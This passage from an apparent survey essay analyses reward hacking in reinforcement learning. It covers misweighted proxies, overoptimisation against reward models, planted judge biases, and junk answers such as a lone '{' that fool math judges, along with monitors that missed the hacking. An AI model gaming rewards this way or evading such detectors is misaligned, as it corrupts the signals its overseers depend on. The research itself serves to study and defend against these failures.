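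Two of the nine proxies are cases of omission. In the COVID environment, the proxy counted public health and the economy but left out politics. The larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues point out that people may resent strict rules when they see few signs of infection. In the glucose environment, the proxy measured health risk, while the true reward was the patient's expected costs. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the total cost rose.

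These omissions fit the form of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Leaving out political cost does little harm as long as governments restrict people only during visible outbreaks. The omission starts to matter when training produces a policy that restricts people early because early restrictions work better.

### The car on the ramp

The speed proxy is harder to classify. Suppose 19 cars drive along the highway at 24 metres per second and one car merges at 20, so the average speed is 23.8. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 26, the average rises to 24.7. Stopping lowers the average by at most one metre per second, since one car in twenty loses 20, so the average still rises if the other cars each gain slightly more than that. The harm under the true reward has no such limit, because the stopped car's commuting time grows for as long as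 it stands there.

This is arguably causal Goodhart. Speed is normally high because traffic is flowing, and flowing traffic also shortens commutes. The policy raises speed in a different way, which doesn't shorten the average commute. The example also passes Garrabrant's test, which is to pick cases where the measure is already high instead of making it high. Among ordinary days of human driving, those with the highest average speed would also have short commutes.

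But ordinary days also contain no cars that stop on the ramp indefinitely, so the test can't distinguish the causal explanation from the extremal one. Separating them would require a pool of recorded traffic that included permanently stopped cars. Picking the fastest recording from that pool could easily select one with a stopped car, because the speed formula gives the same wrong answer whether the policy caused the stop or the experimenter found it. The error therefore comes from a change of regime, which makes it extremal, and the causal explanation describes how the policy produces that change. Both labels are correct, but the extremal one is more useful for finding the error in advance, because it implies checking traffic with stopped cars.

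### Narrowed scope

Pan and colleagues explain scope errors with a city that measures congestion only on its highways and so pushes traffic onto local streets. The measurement may be accurate for the highways. Because it omits local streets, the policy will divert traffic onto them whenever that helps the highways even slightly, though it has no incentive to congest them as an end in itself or to hide the congestion.

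This is another form of omission, in which the unmeasured streets are the unmentioned attributes, so it belongs with the extremal errors. Highway traffic may be a reasonable guide to traffic everywhere while drivers choose their own routes, but not once a policy can move cars between the highway and the unmeasured streets.

The single experiment on scope doesn't isolate the effect of narrowing the area. The true reward is based on commuting time, but the proxy measures speed near the merge, so both the area and the quantity measured change. Replacing commuting time with speed was harmful on its own, so we can't tell from the result how much harm the narrower area did. A cleaner test would measure commuting time in both rewards and change only the area.

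### An error that nobody wrote

One failure was an accident. Pan and colleagues designed an Atari proxy that rewarded long survival and penalised every shot the plane fired, with the game's score as the true reward. The proxy worked better than one might expect because, although larger networks shot less, they survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. But some policies triggered a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. The stationary plane couldn't crash and had no need to shoot, so it earned a high proxy reward.

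This is a change of regime too. A plane normally has to fly well to survive, and flying well also takes it to checkpoints, but a halted plane survives without passing any. The policy exploited a fault in the game and didn't change how the reward was calculated, so this isn't reward tampering.

The table still lists the proxy as harmless because the true reward generally rose with network size. A summary of average trends can hide a serious exploit that only some policies find. The researchers could spot this one because the score and the proxy diverged. If the bug had also awarded points, both rewards would have been high and the policy would have looked excellent. A known true reward therefore reveals an unplanned error only if the error doesn't also corrupt the true reward.

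### Why the angle between rewards matters

The circle's geometry also applies to reinforcement learning in general. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it.

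Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. While the policy is inside the solid, the true reward rises too, provided the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the face instead, and the true reward may then fall.

The same thing happens on the circle. Suppose the policy starts at $x = y = 0.6$, where the true reward is 1.2, and the proxy counts only $x$. The policy first raises $x$ to 0.8 without changing $y$, which raises the true reward to 1.4. It is then on the circle, so it can increase $x$ further only by reducing $y$. It moves along the circle to $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, where the true reward is 1, lower than at the start. With the half-weight proxy, the true reward rises from 1.2 to 1.41 and then falls to 1.34.

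So a fixed misweighting can make the true reward rise and then fall as optimisation increases, even without noise. In Garrabrant's geometric picture of extremal Goodhart, a boundary likewise turns a harmless correlation into a harmful one. A misweighting therefore resembles regressional Goodhart when optimisation is weak and becomes extremal when optimisation is strong enough to reach the limits of what is possible. This would fit the Atari misweighting, which did harm only after longer training.

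Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew a true reward at random, blended it in different proportions with another random reward to make a series of proxies, and varied how strongly they optimised each proxy. As optimisation increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, and this happened less often when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. Human designers don't choose rewards at random, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how often their proxies will fail in this way.

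They also give a stopping rule, which ends training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's direction, where $\theta$ is a known upper bound on the angle. In the example where the proxy counts only $x$, the threshold is 0.71. The policy gains $x$ at a rate of 1 until it reaches the circle, where the rate drops to 0.6, so training stops there, at a true reward of 1.4. The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but it often stopped training too early, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent depending on the environment. An experimenter can calculate the bound on the angle from the true reward, but a designer has to guess it.

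The geometry helps explain why Skalse and colleagues found safe proxies to be so rare. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some change in policy will raise one and lower the other. Restricting the choice to policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because such changes are still possible among them. But if the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, there is always at least one useful proxy that never reverses the true ranking.

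Under this strict standard, a proxy is hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues warn that a proxy being hackable is very different from it being hacked. The four proxies that Pan and colleagues found harmless are almost certainly hackable in this sense.

### Proxies that look right at first

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a narrower definition. They start from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the task, such as human driving. A formula counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

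They reused the traffic, COVID and glucose environments but not the Atari game, and added a small gridworld with a misleading sensor and a language model trained on a learned reward. In the glucose environment they swapped the roles, making health risk the true reward and money the proxy. The results for the three reused environments are below. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

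| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The losses are far larger than the 5 or 29 per cent on the circle. In the glucose environment, saving money raised the patient's health risk to about eight times that of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings to make sure reward hacking occurred, so the figures show how bad it can get but not how often it happens.

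To remedy this, they penalised the policy for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. With the best settings, the penalty raised the true reward above the base policy's in all three environments, to −47.6 in the glucose case. It is a natural remedy for extremal errors because it keeps the policy in situations where the proxy still works.

The definition favours the same kind of error. The proxy can be wrong by any amount where the base policy never goes, but it must agree at least partly with the true reward where the base policy does go, so a formula unrelated to the true reward in everyday behaviour doesn't count as a proxy. The definition can also exclude mild misweightings. On the circle, optimizing the half-weight proxy raises the true reward from the base policy's 1.2 to 1.34, which isn't reward hacking by this definition, even though the true reward reached 1.41 on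 the way.

Whether a proxy qualifies depends on the base policy, because the proxy's correlation with the true reward changes with the behaviour it is measured on. On the policies they were training, Pan and colleagues found that average speed at the on-ramp was the only one of their proxies that correlated negatively with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same proxy when a policy imitating human drivers controlled the cars.

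Later work has mostly tried new remedies in these environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses all three, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses them with two true rewards each. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to do well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They call the procedure that finds this worst reward an adversary. It doesn't add adversarial Goodhart to the testbed, because it is part of the training method and not an agent with its own goals in the traffic or epidemic environment.

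### No evaluator to exploit

All nine proxies are fixed formulas, so none relies on a person or a learned model that might score a confident report above an accurate one. The policies also have no aim besides the proxy reward, so they can't be adversaries in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

The closest thing to an evaluator is a set of automatic detectors that Pan and colleagues built to spot bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. The detectors' accuracy varied by task, and each had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The researchers warn that a policy trained to satisfy a detector would optimise against it, so the detector would have to withstand adversarial attack. They tested the detectors only on policies that had finished training,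 so no policy could learn to fool one.

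## What error does a synthetic gold reward model simulate?

A synthetic gold reward model replaces the human rater. Researchers choose one large reward model, treat its scores as the true reward, and use it to label the comparisons on which they train a smaller proxy. Any proxy error in such a testbed is a failure of the small model to reproduce the large model's scores, which count as correct even where the large model is mistaken.

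Gao and colleagues introduced the design because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. Their experiment has four steps:

1. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series writes pairs of answers to the same instruction.
2. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one always gets the label "preferred", however small the margin. This yields 100,000 comparisons without noise, and the researchers set a tenth of them aside for testing.
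3. The researchers train proxy reward models on the other comparisons. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimise a policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning, and track its gold score.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measure optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. The gold score then follows one formula for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

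$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first under best-of-$n$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method, the proxy's size and the amount of data. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives:

| Samples $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
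|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The last row is far beyond what anyone could run. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000 samples, but they had chosen the formula using data only up to 1,000, so the longer run tested its predictions. Whatever the coefficients, the gold score returns to zero at twice the peak's distance under best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak's distance under reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

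Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves bent down later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

One of the paper's sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower, at −0.34. The testbed was built to show this kind of error. With 30,000 samples, the proxy selected an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as an improvement on the sponge, because the gold model scored it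 higher. Scores on single questions vary a lot, so this example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Why simple noise can't produce the fall

For regressional Goodhart, Gao and colleagues assume the true reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent noise, either normal or confined to a narrow range. With normal noise, the shrinkage formula implies that the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward. The measured gold reward fell while the proxy reward was still rising, so either the noise breaks these assumptions or a category other than regressional Goodhart is involved.

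The proxy's own score rises roughly in proportion to $d$. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret $\alpha$ as the regressional part, with a larger gap between $\alpha$ and the proxy's steeper slope meaning that more of the optimisation has gone into selecting noise. They interpret $\beta$ as mainly extremal, because optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart. For example, if informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then adds words without adding information. They don't expect their results to include adversarial Goodhart, which they define as manipulating the proxy, because their models were too weak to do it. They warn that the fitted curves may break down for more capable systems. The testbed also lacks adversarial Goodhart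 in the narrower sense, since the policy has no aim besides the proxy reward.

This reading is plausible, but it assigns causes to two fitted coefficients. No run changed only the noise, or only the coverage of unfamiliar answers. The nearest thing to such a test is a calculation about collecting fresh labels during training. If the developers retrain the proxy at $k$ equally spaced points, and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

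$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Fresh labels add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score and do not change the $\alpha$ term, as expected if $\beta$ reflects unfamiliar answers. The benefit depends on where the labels come from, because a gold model is right by definition about every new answer, whereas a human rater who overrates confident prose will also overrate it in the new batch.

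### What a limited number of labels can teach

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) isolates the error caused by having too few labels. In its model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and contains no information about the rest. So a policy can do no better than pick the best of the answers it has information about, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average.

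The policy also has a KL budget, $K$. Together the two limits give an upper bound on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Roughly, then, the gain grows with the square root of $K$ or of $\log M$, whichever is smaller. This makes labels a slow way to buy reward. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. Five hundred times the data raises the ceiling by 37 per cent.

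The bound levels off as $K$ grows but doesn't fall. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the labels. With that proxy, any policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger budget can't make the best policy worse. Scarce labels alone therefore produce a plateau. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured requires an additional cause, most likely a network that extrapolates badly from its labels.

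To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$. Finding that peak requires the gold scores, so a developer without them wouldn't know at which $n$ to stop.

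For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, almost the same as the 99.0 per cent explained by a curve in $\log M$. Curves in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained only 80.3 and 57.1 per cent. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ by a statistically significant margin. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. In place of reinforcement learning, they reweighted answers they had already sampled.

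### Noisy labels and ensembles

Gao's gold model always gives consistent labels, whereas human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They rebuilt Gao's experiment with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion, and in some runs they flipped 25 per cent of the labels.

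Their proposed remedy was an ensemble of five proxies, trained on the same labels but with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They tried three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Three made-up answers show how these rules differ, with the penalty set to half the variance of the scores.

| Answer | Five proxy scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
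|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Nonsense that one proxy overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Wrong but fluent, and overrated in the labels | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Between the first two answers, the average picks the nonsense and the two cautious rules pick the good answer. In the experiments, under best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, with or without label noise, while the plain average did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

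In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single proxy, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise concludes that ensembles reduce overoptimisation without removing it.

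All three rules pick the third answer in the table. An ensemble works by detecting disagreement between proxies, and mistaken labels don't cause disagreement when every proxy is trained on them. The success of ensembles when tested against a gold model is therefore good evidence that they help with errors that vary from one training run to the next, but hardly any evidence that they help with errors that come from the labels.

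### When rare errors are enormous

Heavy-tailed noise doesn't meet Gao's regressional assumptions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a single extreme value can outweigh all the others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed a case where the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the independent error follows a power law. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value rises, then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection. This happens because the highest measured values come from extreme errors, which are as likely to occur on a poor option as on a good one.

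El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, or roughly best-of-7.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty that developers use to keep a policy near its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, other policies can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from it. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy could give answers with an error above 1,000 one per cent of the time and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gave answers with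 an error above a million once in 100,000 times, the average would again rise by about 10, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. In both cases, the quality of nearly all the answers would be unchanged.

Another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, squares the ratio of new to old probabilities, so it is about 100,000 and 100 million in the two cases above. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues that limiting this divergence does bound the gap between proxy and true reward, given a minimum correlation between them.

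Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models and, for one of them, searching for texts with unusually high scores. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The highest-scoring text from the search was so improbable that producing it one per cent of the time would take over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, and couldn't search every text, but the results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for ordinary overoptimisation.

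This is puzzling because Kwa and colleagues also proved that light-tailed, independent errors don't cause overoptimisation. They suspect that the errors in Gao's proxies depended on the true reward, but they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Their example of such dependence uses a true reward that is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for middling answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality. Among answers with a proxy reward above 1, the average true reward is 0.74. Above 2 it is 0.57, and above 3 it is 0.34, because most of the top scores now belong to middling answers that got lucky. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit under extreme selection as 0. It works out at 1, but an exact proxy would have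 no limit at all.)

Correlation between error and goal isn't enough to produce this pattern. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that selecting on the measure keeps raising the goal when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. The example above produces the pattern because the size of the noise changes with quality.

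How far the true reward falls is also evidence about the error. If the error is independent of the goal, a better answer always has a better chance of being selected, however heavy the error's tail. Selection may then be wasted effort, but it can't bring the average true reward below its starting value. Gao's best-of-$n$ formula falls below that value, which is zero, once $d$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$. A measured fall below zero would rule out independent error of any kind.

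### Can noise or a related model replace a person?

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it omits the gap between the labels and what people intend. Wen and colleagues call this gap rater error.

Random label flips don't fill this gap. The table below gives the chance that the majority chooses the worse answer if several people compare the same two answers.

| Labels for the pair | Each label is wrong 25% of the time, at random | 75% of raters prefer the worse answer |
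|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 90% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but reinforces shared bias. A network trained on many similar pairs averages out random mistakes in much the same way, even if each pair has only one label. This fits another result from Aouad and colleagues, who drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always preferring the higher score. A third of the labels changed, yet the reward still grew at close to the predicted rate. Their noise is more realistic than uniform flipping because it falls mostly on close calls, but the labels still favour the better answer on average. Human disagreement of 25 per cent could combine carelessness and shared bias, and random flips reproduce only the carelessness.

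A gold model has systematic errors, as the riddle showed, but the testbed counts them as correct. If the gold model and the proxy come from the same family, they may also share tendencies from their original training, making the proxy error look smaller than it would against a person's judgments.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran into this problem in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of stories that Reddit users had voted on, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. They used it to label data for smaller judges, then used those judges to train policies to write stories. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered directly. The gold judge, the smaller judges and the policies all came from the Qwen3 family.

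The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the judges that answered directly did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave a higher peak rating to policies trained by the direct-answer judges. Raychev and colleagues offer an untested hypothesis: the gold judge also answers directly, so it may share preferences with judges of its own type. When they asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the direct-answer side in 42, which is close to chance. That judge was another Qwen3 model, so even a clear result would not have been conclusive.

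In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the direct-answer policy's best-rated stage had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect repetition across hundreds of them, though a person who read a few dozen would notice it. The gold ratings alone did not reveal the problem, and the researchers found it by inspecting the text.

Using a gold model from a different family than the proxies, as Aouad and colleagues did with a Llama gold model and Qwen proxies, should reduce the overlap but may not remove it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that some language-model judges reward answers consisting only of punctuation or generic opening phrases, and that such errors can carry over to judges from other families. Even with an unrelated gold model, the rater's error is zero by definition. Simulating that error requires a true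 reward that is separate from the labels, and labels that differ from it in a consistent direction.

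## Can planting a known bias supply the missing systematic error?

A planted bias is a known flaw that the experimenter deliberately adds to a reward source. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed this way for training in which a language model acts as the judge and scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They treat the judge's score as a sum:

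$$\text{score} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

In ordinary training nobody can observe the three terms separately, so Wang and colleagues use two judges. A clean judge scores the answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as a particular phrase. The policy trains on

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b,$$

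where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The average gap between the two scores is therefore half the share of answers with the feature. A gap of 0.1 means that one answer in five has it.

Under this reward, a mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.6 gets 1.1 if it contains the phrase, which beats a perfect answer without it. But a perfect answer with the phrase gets 1.5, the highest possible score. The policy can therefore earn the bonus without giving up any quality, unless the feature itself interferes with the task. If the feature doesn't interfere, quality suffers only when the policy learns to include the phrase instead of learning to do the task.

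The planted bonus is a misweighting like those in the hand-written rewards, since the phrase has a true weight of zero but a weight of 0.5 in the proxy. A policy exploits it causally, because adding the phrase raises the score without improving quality. Training the same policy without the bonus removes this effect, so comparing the two runs isolates the error.

### Which planted biases did training exploit?

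Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time, in both an instruction-following task and a health question-answering task. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free". The tone bias rewarded blessings and other warm closings, the self-praise bias rewarded statements praising the answer itself, and the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure. The policy was a small language model with 4 billion parameters, trained by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

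During training, models learned to exploit six of the eight planted biases. In those runs the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which the researchers judged that hacking had begun, and the trained model's score on a separate benchmark for the same task.

| Task | Planted bias | Start of hacking | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
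| Instructions | Lexical | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Tone | Not exploited | – |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Tone | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Lexical | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | Format | Not exploited | – |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage, about 10 points on each benchmark. The lexical and tone biases in the health task did much less. The runs with these two biases lost most of the improvement that clean training would have brought, but the model still scored no lower than the 42.8 it had before training. Going by the benchmark, then, these runs wouldn't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

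The damage was also easy to miss. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge shares some of the planted preferences.

To explain the differences in timing, they measured whether each feature tended to occur in successful answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was rarer in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while the lexical and tone features were about equally common in both. They conclude that hacking begins sooner when the feature is associated with success. The six runs fit this fairly well, but their check with other bonus sizes doesn't. With $\alpha$ at 0.3 or 1.0, the format feature was more closely associated with success than the health task's lexical feature, yet hacking began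 much later (step 316 against 133, and step 262 against 70).

How hard the feature is to produce probably matters too. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format feature 66 per cent of the time and each of the other three at least 95 per cent of the time. The format feature also spread more slowly, taking 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers, while the health task's lexical feature went from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps.

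Because the experimenters know what they planted, they can also test methods for detecting it. Wang and colleagues gave several detectors the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, and asked them when the hacking had begun. The best detector, an AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training, was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read a few answers at fixed intervals along with the model's reasoning, each raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

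The "true" reward here is still a score from a language model, the clean judge. Two of the researchers rescored a sample of answers with the same rubric, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. This is evidence that the clean judge applies the rubric accurately, but it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

An experimenter who plants a bias chooses the judge's flaw. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) left the judges' flaws as they were and planted habits in the policy instead. Their judges compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and some accept junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 such patterns on 471 problems.

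A flaw matters in training only if the policy produces something that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards it can expect per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times (\text{share of answers with the pattern}) \times (\text{share the judge accepts}),$$

where 256 is the number of answers per step. A pattern that makes up 4 per cent of answers and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 6. One that makes up 0.3 per cent and fools it 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of only 0.7.

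The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced the patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers mixed them into its training examples before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages so that every pattern appeared at all three. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern independently of how often the judge accepted it.

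Training exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. On the runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 per cent of the time. For the acceptance rate alone, the figure was 94 per cent, so the advantage of exposure is modest by this measure.

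The tests that set the two factors against each other are more convincing. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often, and recorded their prediction before training. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first. In another four runs, they blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted which remaining pattern the policy would exploit first in three of them.

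A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited a judge with 98 per cent accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the model it was built from, which had 93 per cent accuracy, in only one of three.

Difficulty mattered a great deal. Training exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted habits, and in none of the runs on easy ones. The reason lies in how GRPO compares answers. With eight answers to a prompt, an accepted answer gets a push of

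$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

where $q$ is the share of the eight that the judge accepts. If it accepts a fifth of answers, as it roughly did on hard problems, the push is 1.9. If it accepts two-thirds, the push is 0.7. When honest attempts usually fail, a successful cheat stands out.

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not necessarily which one it exploits at the end of training. In four runs, the policy first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often, and in three of those it had switched to the other pattern by the end. Once nearly every answer uses the first pattern, answers that use a more reliable one score above average, provided the policy still produces them occasionally.

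These results come from one small model, 300 training steps and 14 known patterns. In the three runs without planted habits, the policy exploited nothing, even though the judge was the most vulnerable of the seven. A testbed can therefore contain a serious flaw and show no hacking, because its policy never encounters the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* similarly reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

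Anyone reading a lone "{" would reject it, so in the three-layer scheme these loopholes belong to the gap between the training reward and a person's judgment and aren't rater errors.

### Removing one bias can disturb another

One way to test a correction for reward bias is to plant a bias, apply the correction, and see whether the bias goes away. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't enough, because flaws such as biases towards length and confidence tend to be correlated, so removing one can shift the policy's behaviour on another. The paper calls this effect reward bias substitution.

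Developers usually check a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this set the audit distribution and prove that no score computed on it alone can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

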